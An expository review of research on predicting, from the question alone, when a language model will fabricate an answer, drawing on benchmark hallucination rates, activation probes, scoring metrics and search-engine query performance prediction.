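# Predicting from the query alone when a language model will fabricate

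## What is predicted before the answer exists, and how predictions are scored

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. When a user asks for a fact the model lacks, the reply may be "I don't know", but often it is a made-up name, date or citation, written in the same tone as a correct answer. Researchers call this whole family of failures hallucination. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific false claim stated as fact. Most tools against fabrication inspect the finished answer. A smaller line of research tries to estimate the risk from the question. A method that does this before the model produces its first answer token is called a pre-generation predictor.

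Predicting fabrication before the model answers is appealing mostly for practical reasons. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) note that a system warned this early can decline the question, look up documents first or hand the question to another model, without generating an answer that it would then throw away.

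In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) illustrate fabrication with an invented exchange in which a user asks who first travelled to Mars and the model replies "Sarah Collins in 2022". Nobody has been to Mars, but nothing in the reply's wording distinguishes it from a true answer. Newer models still give confident answers without the knowledge to support them. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

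### How often current models answer when they should decline

Some of the most current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions in business, law, health, software engineering and other fields, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs on most leading models. A model may decline any question without penalty. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Google's models have much lower rates, with Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

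The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Calculating the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly also requires its net score, which Artificial Analysis reports as correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, one release behind the company's newest model, has 68% correct and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or half-answered the remaining 10%. Carbon's net score of 54, combined with its 11% rate, implies about 59% correct and a little under 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers.

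Models have improved at this. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong. Those scores cannot be compared directly with today's, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set in October and removed the questions that had become easy for models. The revision lowered most models' scores, so the progress is, if anything, larger than the raw numbers suggest.

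How many facts a model knows and how readily it declines to answer when it doesn't know are separate traits. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate of all, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with roughly a billion parameters. A model that size can store few of the answers, but it declines to answer instead of guessing. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall and fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers. The balance can also shift between versions of a model. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score.

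### Four outcomes and two factors

A response to a factual question can be correct, false, or an abstention, such as "I don't know". A false response is fabricated if the model lacks the answer but presents a specific one as fact. It is merely wrong if the model presents it as a guess, or if the model answers correctly when the question is worded differently.

Alansari and Luqman define fabrication differently. They distinguish it from factual contradiction, as when a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, by whether anything in the real world exists to check the claim against. By this criterion, an invented birth year for a real but obscure botanist changes from a fabrication to a contradiction once someone finds the parish register. This is a sensible way to sort finished answers, but for prediction it is more useful to ask whether the model had the answer, because it might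 be possible to tell that from the question in advance.

The chance of a fabrication then splits into two factors:

P(fabricate | question) = P(lacks the answer) × P(answers anyway, given that it lacks it)

The benchmark figures above give rough estimates of both factors. If we assume that a model lacks the answer whenever its response is not correct, Fable 5.1 lacks the answer to 32% of the questions and answers anyway in about 69% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives the 22% reported earlier. For Carbon, the factors are about 41% and 11%.

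The formula is an approximation because a model that lacks the answer sometimes guesses right, which makes the product too large. The excess is small for open questions about dates and names but would be serious for four-option multiple choice. The product also excludes errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, though these are hard to distinguish from other errors in a benchmark.

Few studies measure this product. Miftakhova and Zaytsev follow a common practice of counting a response as correct if it contains the reference answer or is close enough to it in wording and meaning, and as an error otherwise. Under this rule, "I don't know" counts as an error, just as an invented name like Sarah Collins does. The rule also misses some fabrications, because a response that contains the right answer counts as correct even if the details around it are false. A predictor fitted to these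 labels learns to recognise questions to which the model lacks the answer. It therefore predicts ignorance, the first factor, but the labels don't train it to predict the second.

How much that matters depends on the model. A perfect predictor of what a model doesn't know would flag about 32 of every 100 benchmark questions for Fable 5.1, and the model would have answered 22 of those wrongly. For Carbon it would flag about 41, but on roughly 36 of those the model would have declined to answer, or answered only in part, even without the predictor.

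Some evaluations come closer to measuring fabrication. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) observe that most earlier work scored its signals against broad notions of correctness or quality, with no explicit criterion for hallucination. In one of their tasks, which uses short questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, they exclude abstentions and compare only right answers with wrong ones. In another, they ask about things that do not exist and record whether the model accepts the false premise. They note that this measures failure to abstain and does not directly identify fabricated statements.

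### The target is a probability

A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it then draws one. A setting called temperature governs the draw: at 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the likeliest token. Before the answer exists, then, there is no single outcome to predict. Miftakhova and Zaytsev define the target as the model's error probability on the prompt, over its own distribution of answers:

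p(x) = Σ P(a | x) × wrong(a)

Here x is the prompt, the sum runs over every answer a the model could give, P(a | x) is the probability that it gives a, and wrong(a) is 1 if a is incorrect and 0 if it is correct.

Suppose a user asks in what year a certain bridge opened, and the true answer is 1887. The model gives 1887 with probability 0.30, 1885 and 1889 with 0.15 each, and four other years with 0.10 each. Many studies take only the most likely answer, which is correct here, so they would label the question safe. But for a user who gets a sampled answer, the error probability is 0.70.

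The label can also be "failure" when the model is usually right. Suppose a model puts 24% of its probability on each of three acceptable wordings of the right answer and 28% on one wrong answer. The wrong answer is the most likely single string, so the label is "failure", although the model is right 72% of the time. Miftakhova and Zaytsev show that in extreme cases the label from the top answer can differ from the true risk by almost 1, the largest possible gap.

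Researchers can't add up the probabilities of all possible wrong answers, so they estimate the error probability by sampling several answers and calculating the fraction that are wrong. This fraction is right on average, and no other estimate with that property varies less. Some newer predictors train on it directly. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sample ten answers, which still leaves the estimate quite noisy. For the bridge question, the standard error is about 0.14, so six or eight wrong answers in ten would be as ordinary as seven.

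Error probability also differs from uncertainty, although the two are often correlated. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same false answer every time, in which case its error probability is 1 even though its answers don't vary. Alansari and Luqman describe this as a persistent weakness of detection methods that rely on a model's confidence.

### What "from the query alone" allows

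Predictors differ in how much information they use besides the question. Some use only the question's text. These can simply count words, a baseline that Miftakhova and Zaytsev include. A more elaborate kind, called an assessor, is a separate model trained on questions and records of which ones the target model got right. Predictors that use only the text work for any model, including one available to outsiders only through a paid interface.

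A predictor with somewhat more access also uses the number of times the person, place or thing in the question appears in the model's training data. The leading companies do not publish this data, so researchers studying their models have to use a stand-in such as Wikipedia page views.

The most demanding predictors also run the model once over the question, without generating any text. To read a question, a model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The vectors are called the model's activations, or hidden states, and whoever runs the model can copy them at any layer. This takes almost no extra computation if the system was going to answer anyway, since the model has to read the question first. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which in practice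 means an open-weight model or the cooperation of the company that owns it.

People can't interpret a list of several thousand numbers directly, so researchers fit a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, usually with the logistic function. For example, if an activation has only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7. The logistic function converts this to a risk of about 0.67. Researchers fit the probe by adjusting its weights, without changing the language model, until the risks match the recorded outcomes on a set of training questions as closely as possible.

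Those training outcomes come from answers that the model did write, so "before the answer exists" applies only once the predictor is in use. Asking a model how confident it is that it could answer is a borderline case, because the model generates text but no part of the answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev count this among the methods that work before generation.

Methods that run after the model has answered can use more information. Agnimo and colleagues catalogue 46 measures of uncertainty, most of which need at least one finished response. Some use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Others sample several answers and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy, for instance, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Another method prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true. All of these methods take time,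 and resampling takes the most, because five extra answers mean generating five more responses. Agnimo and colleagues use the term "black-box" for methods that need only text and no access to the model's internals. The term can mislead here, because most of these methods depend on several sampled answers and so cannot give a warning in advance.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose two predictors, A and B, score the same ten questions before a model answers them. B's scores are A's divided by ten.

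| Question | Risk from A | Risk from B | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.080 | abstained |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.070 | abstained |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.060 | correct |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.050 | fabricated |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.040 | correct |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.030 | correct |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.025 | fabricated |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.020 | correct |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.015 | correct |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | correct |

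Under the usual label, anything that is not correct is a failure, which gives four failures and six successes. The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. One can compute it by comparing every failure with every success, which makes 24 pairs. Among the failures, questions 1 and 2 each score higher than all six successes, question 4 scores higher than five, and question 7 scores higher than three. So 20 of the 24 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

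The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, starts from what a user might do with the scores, namely throw out the riskiest cases first. With all ten questions kept, 60% of the responses are correct. Discard question 1 and the share rises to six in nine, discard question 2 as well and it is six in eight, and so on until only question 10 is left. The average share over these ten steps is 0.811. An ideal ranking, which discards all four failures first, would average 0.887, and discarding at random would stay at 0.600. PRR, as Agnimo and colleagues define it, is the fraction of the possible gain that the predictor achieves:

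PRR = (predictor − random) / (ideal − random) = (0.811 − 0.600) / (0.887 − 0.600) ≈ 0.74

A value of 0 is no better than random discarding, and a negative value is worse.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. A and B rank the questions identically, so both have an AUROC of 0.83 and a PRR of 0.74, but they differ in calibration. A predictor is calibrated if its scores match the observed failure rates, so that about 20% of the cases scored at 0.20 fail. The five questions that A rates riskiest have an average score of 0.60, and three of them failed. The five it rates safest average 0.20, and one failed. A is therefore calibrated on these two groups, though groups of five would be far too small to establish this in a real study. B gives the same groups average scores of 0.06 and 0.02. A system that looks up the answer whenever the risk is at least 0.50 would do so for four questions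 if it used A, and would catch three of the four failures. If it used B, it would never look anything up.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A predictor that gave all ten questions a risk of 0.40 would match the overall failure rate exactly, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

All of these numbers also depend on whether a failure means ignorance or only fabrication. If we drop the two abstentions, as Agnimo and colleagues do in their short-question task, and measure only how well A separates fabrications from correct answers, A orders 8 of 12 pairs correctly and its AUROC falls to 0.67. If we keep all ten questions and measure how well A separates fabrications from both correct answers and abstentions, it orders 8 of 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. A's scores are unchanged and still rank ignorance well, but its highest risk scores went to the questions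 the model would decline, not the ones where it would fabricate.

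## How search engines predict that a query will fail

Search researchers were trying to predict failure long before anyone asked a language model a factual question. Their task, query performance prediction, is to estimate how good a query's results will be without human judgements of which returned documents are relevant. Since the early 2000s, researchers have developed simple formulas for this and a standard way of scoring them, but have found that they can predict little about the quality of the results from the query alone.

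### What a search engine has to foresee

Some queries fail because their words fit several subjects. *Predicting the Effectiveness of Queries and Retrieval Systems* (Hauff, 2010) describes submitting "jaguar" to Yahoo in August 2009. Seven of the first ten results were about cars and three about the animal. The first page about Apple's Jaguar operating system was at rank 409.

Users often can't know that a query is ambiguous, because they don't know what the collection holds. In *Predicting Query Performance*, Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft (2002) give the example of someone who searches a set of 1988 news stories for "World Cup" and means football. The collection has more articles on World Cup chess, so most of the results are about chess. Other queries fail because the collection has nothing on the subject. If an engine could predict either failure, it could prompt the user to rephrase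 or try a different search method.

Carmel and Yom-Tov's 2010 book on the subject divides the predictors into two families. Pre-retrieval predictors use the query and statistics the engine already has about its documents. Post-retrieval predictors also use the results, so they can be computed only after the search has run.

To test either kind of predictor, researchers need to know how good the results were. They mostly use collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which include queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. Each of Hauff's data sets required between 32,000 and 87,000 judgements, which would take 267 to 724 hours at thirty seconds per document. But researchers need these judgements only to test a predictor, and an engine can then use the predictor on new queries without them.

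The usual measure of result quality is average precision. For each relevant document, one computes the share of results up to and including that document that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the engine ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

The predictor's score is its correlation with this measured quality across a set of queries. Three coefficients are common, and all run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Pearson's r measures how closely the points fit a straight line. Spearman's ρ does the same for ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of query pairs that the predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC is a similar measure of correctly ordered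 pairs.

A predictor's scores can correlate highly with result quality without being calibrated. Hauff distinguishes three aims: identifying difficult queries, ranking queries by expected quality, and predicting the quality itself on a scale from 0 to 1. Most predictors are suited only to the first two. Their raw scores depend on the statistics of the collection, so a score of 4 may indicate different quality in a newspaper archive than on the web.

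### Predictions from the words of the query

Most pre-retrieval predictors are based on the idea that specific queries do better than vague ones. A crude one uses average word length. "Agoraphobia" has eleven letters, while the words in "Abuses of E-Mail" average under five, so the first query should do better. But short terms can be specific too, such as a technical code that occurs in only three documents.

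It is more reliable to count how many documents contain each word. If a collection has N documents and df(w) of them contain the word w, the word's inverse document frequency, or IDF, is log(N / df(w)). For a query of m words:

average IDF = (1/m) × Σ log(N / df(w))

For example, in a collection of a million documents, the two words of query A occur in 100,000 and 50,000 documents. With logarithms to base 10, their IDFs are log(10) = 1 and log(20) ≈ 1.30, averaging 1.15. The two words of query B occur in 100 and 10 documents, so their IDFs are 4 and 5, averaging 4.5. The predictor therefore ranks B far above A. Variants use the highest IDF in the query instead of the average.

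He and Ounis proposed two alternatives. Query scope counts the documents that contain at least one of the query's words, n(Q), and gives a higher score when there are fewer of them:

query scope = −log(n(Q) / N)

Simplified clarity replaces document counts with the number of times a word occurs in the whole collection, tf(w), out of T words in total. It also subtracts a little for longer queries:

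simplified clarity = log₂(1/m) + (1/m) × Σ log₂(T / tf(w))

Zhao and colleagues took a somewhat different view of what makes a query easy. A good query word should be rare across documents but should occur often overall, because then a few documents use it heavily and are probably about it. Their collection-query similarity multiplies the two properties:

similarity of w = (1 + ln tf(w)) × ln(1 + N / df(w))

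The query's score is the sum, average or maximum of its words' scores. To compare all four predictors, suppose that the million documents contain 500 million words. Suppose also that A's two words occur 250,000 and 100,000 times, independently of each other, and that B's two words occur 250 and 20 times, never in the same document.

| Predictor | Query A (common words) | Query B (rare words) |
|---|---|---|
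| Average IDF | 1.15 | 4.50 |
| Query scope | 0.84 | 3.96 |
| Simplified clarity | 10.6 | 21.8 |
| Average collection-query similarity | 35 | 53 |

B does better on all four. But its rarest word, which occurs in ten documents, has a collection-query similarity score of 46, lower than the 60 for its word that occurs in a hundred.

None of these formulas takes account of how the words relate to each other. As Hauff points out, "foot" and "porch" may each be rarer than "American" and "football", yet the second pair makes the better query because the words belong together. Pointwise mutual information measures this by comparing how often two words share a document with how often they would do so by chance:

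relatedness of a and b = log₂( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

By chance, the two words of query A would appear together in 5,000 of the million documents. If they actually appear together in 20,000, their relatedness is log₂(4) = 2. One-word queries have no pairs, so they get a score of zero.

Another approach measures term-weight variability, the standard deviation of a word's weight across the documents that contain it. If the weights are all about the same, the engine has little basis for ranking one document above another.

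Researchers have also tried to predict failure using outside sources such as WordNet, a dictionary database. WordNet lists 35 senses for "go" and one for "agoraphobia", so the number of senses could indicate ambiguity. This hardly worked on most of Hauff's query sets, partly because many queries consisted of names such as "Chevrolet" or "Peer Gynt", which WordNet doesn't cover.

### How well the query's words predict its results

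Hauff, Hiemstra and de Jong (2008) tested 22 pre-retrieval predictors on three TREC collections in *A survey of pre-retrieval query performance predictors*. Hauff's thesis gives detailed results for many of them. These are the Pearson correlations with average precision for a standard search method of the time:

| Predictor | News articles | Web pages | US government sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IDF | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
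| Query scope | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Simplified clarity | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Maximum collection-query similarity | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average term relatedness | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Maximum term-weight variability | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Average IDF predicts well on news but poorly on the web, where its correlation is small enough to be due to chance. Maximum term-weight variability is the most consistent predictor, with a Kendall's τ between 0.28 and 0.41, which means it orders roughly 64% to 71% of query pairs correctly. Most of the better predictors can't be told apart statistically. With 150 queries, the 95% confidence interval for average IDF's correlation on news runs from 0.39 to 0.63.

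The correlations also depend heavily on the search engine. On one set of fifty queries, the correlation for average IDF was 0.81 with a primitive engine and 0.59 with one about twice as accurate. On another set, Hauff tested the predictors on the many systems that research groups had entered at TREC. Kendall's τ for maximum IDF ranged from 0.48 down to −0.03 and was generally lower for better systems. A predictor built on word counts works best for an engine that ranks mainly by word counts, so researchers can get a higher correlation by testing it on a worse engine.

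Small query sets can also make useless predictors look accurate. Hauff fitted a regression to 75 predictors made of random numbers and got a correlation above 0.9 with the queries' real average precision. The correlation was still above 0.6 after the usual statistical adjustment for the number of predictors. Only testing on queries not used in the fitting can expose this problem. A probe that uses several thousand numbers from a language model's activations has the same risk.

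### Predictions from the search results

Once the search has run, the engine can check whether the results hang together. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues' clarity score compares the words in the retrieved documents with the words in the collection as a whole. It first builds a distribution of words for the query, P(w | Q), by averaging over documents that contain at least one query word and giving more weight to those that fit the query better. (In 2002 such a table of word probabilities was itself called a language model.) Then:

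clarity = Σ P(w | Q) × log₂( P(w | Q) / P(w) )

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and P(w) is the word's share of the collection. If "bank" makes up 2% of the query's distribution but 0.1% of the collection, it contributes 0.02 × log₂(20) ≈ 0.09 bits. The score is high when the results are about a single subject, because they use a few words more often than the collection does, and near zero when they cover a mixture of subjects and so resemble the collection.

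A query about changes in the prime lending rate scored 2.85 bits. The word "bank", which isn't in the query, contributed most to that score. A second query, which asked what adjustments should follow "once federal action occurs", scored 0.37.

Two later predictors use the scores by which the engine ranks its documents. Weighted information gain, or WIG, measures how far the top k documents score above the collection as a whole:

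WIG = (1/k) × Σ (s(d) − s(C)) / √m

Here s(d) is a document's score, s(C) is the score the collection would get as one enormous document, and m is again the number of query words. Normalised query commitment, or NQC, measures the spread of the top scores:

NQC = standard deviation of the top k scores / |s(C)|

Suppose two four-word queries both have s(C) = 2. The top five documents score 12, 9, 5, 4 and 4 for the first query and 7, 7, 7, 6.5 and 6.5 for the second. Both lists average 6.8, so WIG is 2.4 for each. NQC is 1.59 for the first and 0.12 for the second. NQC assumes that relevant documents stand out from the rest, and only the first query has documents that do.

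Looking at the search results usually improves the prediction, but only modestly. On six sets of TREC queries, Cronen-Townsend and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.37 to 0.58 for clarity, which uses the results, and 0.29 to 0.47 for average IDF, which does not. Average IDF had the higher correlation on one set.

Predicting which wording of the same request will work best is harder. Cronen-Townsend and colleagues used 1,804 distinct queries covering 50 topics, with dozens of wordings per topic. Across all the queries, clarity had a correlation of 0.39, and average IDF did little better than chance. Within a topic, the correlation for clarity averaged 0.25 and was negative for a few topics. In *Tasks, queries, and rankers in pre-retrieval performance prediction*, Thomas, Scholer and colleagues separated the effects of task and wording on six pre-retrieval predictors, using 100 tasks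 and 28,869 queries. The predictors depended more on the task than on the wording, so they are a poor guide to whether rephrasing would help.

Clarity also can't detect when a query picks out a coherent set of documents on the wrong subject, and no refinement of the formula can fix this. One query for a topic on the telephone company MCI was worded "Multiport Communications Interface", apparently because software had expanded the initials wrongly. The query has a high clarity score because the documents it picks out are coherent, but none of them is about the company, and its average precision is zero. Similarly, a language model can give the same false answer every time.

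### Neural search engines and language models as judges

Modern engines often use neural networks in place of word counts, or on top of them. *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models* (Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared the older predictors on BM25, a classic word-matching method, and ANCE, a neural method that turns queries and documents into vectors and compares them. The table gives each predictor's Pearson correlation with the quality of the first ten results, over four years of TREC queries for BM25 and two for ANCE.

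| Predictor | BM25, 2019–2022 | ANCE, 2019 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.09 to 0.36 | −0.09 and −0.09 |
| WIG | 0.31 to 0.62 | 0.52 and 0.22 |
| NQC | 0.13 to 0.51 | 0.55 and 0.41 |
| Language model asked to predict the quality score | −0.07 to 0.24 | 0.14 and −0.13 |
| Language model judging 200 documents one by one | 0.39 to 0.72 | 0.71 and 0.46 |

Clarity fails for the neural engine, but NQC still works. The last two rows both use the language model LLaMA-7B. It does badly when given two worked examples and asked for a quality score. Meng and colleagues got better results by training it to judge whether each document is relevant and computing the score from its judgements. Training it to state the score directly helped much less.

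The correlations for BM25 are lower when the target is how high the first relevant document ranks, which is closer to whether a question gets its answer. They fall to between 0.03 and 0.29 for WIG and between 0.15 and 0.23 for NQC.

NQC predicts poorly for neural rerankers, which reorder a first list of results. In *RAQG-QPP*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) measured a Kendall's τ of only 0.01 to 0.25 for four such systems. They raised τ by finding similar queries in a log of past searches, predicting the quality of those queries' results too, and averaging the predictions. With one similar query, τ reached about 0.4 for systems that start from BM25. For systems with a stronger neural first stage, the best values were nearer 0.3. They conclude that prediction gets harder as retrieval improves, which agrees with Hauff's finding from sixteen years earlier. This is probably because a better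 engine no longer fails on the queries that look hard, so its remaining failures have fewer outward signs. If so, predictors of fabrication may also become less accurate as language models improve.

Some rerankers are language models, so they can be asked how well they ranked the documents. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5 models in *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* and found that the stated confidence was above 0.8 for most queries, whatever the actual quality. Measuring how well a model's ranking agreed with twenty resampled ones worked better. For four models, this agreement had Spearman correlations of 0.34 to 0.39 with a measure of ranking quality. It was also better calibrated than document-by-document judging in almost all cases. However, as with resampling answers, the method takes a lot of computation and misses mistakes that the model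 repeats every time.

Although results usually carry more information than the query, a trained predictor can do well without them. *VQPP* (Lutu, Poesina and Ionescu, 2026) tested predictors on video search with tens of thousands of queries, compared with the few hundred typical of text collections. BERT, a small language model trained on past queries and their outcomes, used only the query and beat every predictor that inspected the retrieved videos, on both data sets and both search systems. The comparison somewhat favours BERT, because the test queries are captions in the same style as the training queries. Still, BERT was used here in the same way as an assessor for language models, and the result suggests that the older pre-retrieval predictors are weak partly because of their formulas.

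### What corresponds to these predictors in a language model

A language model that answers from memory has no list of results, so the two families carry over only loosely.

| In a search engine | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Available before the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the query; predictors trained on past queries | Wording of the question; assessors | Yes |
| Word counts in the collection (IDF, query scope) | Entity frequency in the training data | Yes |
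| Coherence of the retrieved documents (clarity) | Agreement among several sampled answers | No |
| Scores of the top documents (WIG, NQC) | Probabilities of the possible next tokens | Only for the first token |

A probe on activations falls between the two families. It uses something the system has computed for this input, as a post-retrieval predictor does, but needs no output, like a pre-retrieval predictor. Search research therefore offers no direct estimate of how well probes should work. For the first two rows, it roughly suggests that a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 would be normal and that performance would vary across collections and systems.

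The relationship in the second row also reverses for language models. A rare word makes a search query specific and often easier, while a rare entity makes the answer harder for a language model to recall.

Suppose a user asks for the birth year of a botanist whose surname occurs in ten of a million documents. The surname has an IDF of 5, and a search engine will probably rank those ten documents at the top, where one good document is enough to answer the question. A language model trained on the same million documents can't look any of them up. It has to rely on what it learned from those ten mentions, and models recall facts about rarely mentioned people less reliably. A designer who borrowed average IDF from search and still treated a high value as a sign of success would rate this question among the safest, though it is among the most likely to lead to a fabricated date.

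A predictor for language models has to count mentions of the entity. Changing the sign on word rarity isn't enough, because a rare word can name a famous person, as "Schwarzenegger" does, and common words can name an obscure one, as "John Baker" usually does. A question about an obscure John Baker is hard for both systems, because the search engine can't tell which John Baker the user means and the model's training data contains little about him. Rarity also helps a search engine only up to a point, since the search fails if no document contains the name.

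### Systems that search and then answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds documents on the user's question and a language model processes them before answering. The search predictors apply directly to the search step. It is less obvious whether they also predict the quality of the answer, since the model may answer correctly without the documents or misinterpret good ones.

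Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B answered each question after reading the top two documents. They scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference, so a low score means a wrong answer and not necessarily a fabricated one. They predicted two quantities. One is the F1 of the answer. The other is the usefulness of the documents:

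usefulness = F1 with the documents − F1 without them

A passage's usefulness can be negative, meaning that it makes the model's answer worse, even when a human judge would call the passage relevant. When asked who won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar from memory. It got the question wrong after reading a passage that was about him but left out his name.

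Besides the search predictors, Tian and colleagues used measures of the documents' perplexity, readability and general quality. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, in this case how surprising the documents are given the question. All of these measures are available before the model answers. For comparison, they included the perplexity of the finished answer, a common measure of the model's confidence. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across three search engines.

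| Predictors | Usefulness of the documents | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search predictors combined | 0.20–0.22 | 0.25–0.30 |
| The same, plus document perplexity, readability and quality | 0.21–0.24 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Perplexity of the finished answer alone | 0.14–0.15 | 0.26–0.30 |
| All of the above | 0.25–0.26 | 0.37–0.40 |

These correlations are low, and lower than the better ones for search itself. But the pre-generation predictors together do about as well as the model's confidence in its finished answer. Combining them with that confidence works better than using either alone, so the two seem to contain different information. As the number of documents the model read grew from two to ten, the pre-generation predictors became less accurate and answer perplexity became more accurate.

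No single search predictor worked for every engine. NQC had a correlation of 0.12 with answer quality for one engine and −0.13 for another, so a designer who chose it based on its results for the first engine would have done worse than guessing on the second.

Huly, Carmel and Kurland (2025) studied prediction for text completion and defined the usefulness of retrieved text differently, as how much it reduces the uncertainty of the model's output. This definition is practical because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Tian and colleagues object that it has no connection to factual accuracy. A document that made a model surer of a false answer would count as useful.

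In newer systems the model decides when to search and writes its own queries, often several in a row. *Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang et al., 2025) examined two such agentic models, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on the same 3,610 questions. It applied post-retrieval predictors to each model's first query and compared the scores with the F1 of the final answer. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 and were higher for Search-R1, the more accurate model. Combining the predictions for all of a model's queries might predict answer quality better.

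Answer quality tended to be lower when the model ran more searches, with correlations of −0.11 to −0.32. The predicted quality of the results also tended to fall from one search to the next. Tian and colleagues suggest that poor results add noise to the model's reasoning and send it off topic. Alternatively, hard questions may lead to both more searches and worse answers. However, when Search-R1 used a better search engine, a neural one in place of BM25, its average number of searches fell from 2.5 to 2.0 and its F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.57.

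## How often the training data mention the entity

The simplest way to predict which questions a model can't answer is to count how often its training data mention the entity. Two research groups tested this independently in late 2022, and most later work builds on theirs.

### The first counts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with models' accuracy on two question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten such documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had about ten thousand.

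The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document by hand for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest only mentioned both names.

Human annotators who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. To test the effect of the documents directly, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document from the training text (about 30% of it), and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had once had many documents but hardly changed on the rare ones, which the original model mostly got wrong anyway. This suggests that the documents cause the model to learn the answer.

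In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wanted a signal they could compute from the question alone, so they couldn't count mentions of the answer. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They sampled facts at random from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, and used templates to turn them into questions. They used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article as a proxy for how often the subject is discussed on the web.

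Studies of entity frequency mostly report correlations, or accuracy by frequency band, instead of AUROC. For example, the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 for the small model GPT-Neo-1.3B and about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. We can roughly convert these correlations to AUROC by assuming that log page views follow a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. A correlation of 0.4 then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 at GPT-3's overall accuracy of 35%, and a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to less than 0.6 at any accuracy between 10% and 50%.

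How well page views predict accuracy also depends on the type of relation. They predicted little for countries and sports, which models often got right even for obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues think the models were guessing from clues in the name or giving the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour. Page views were more useful for directors and authors, which are hard to guess.

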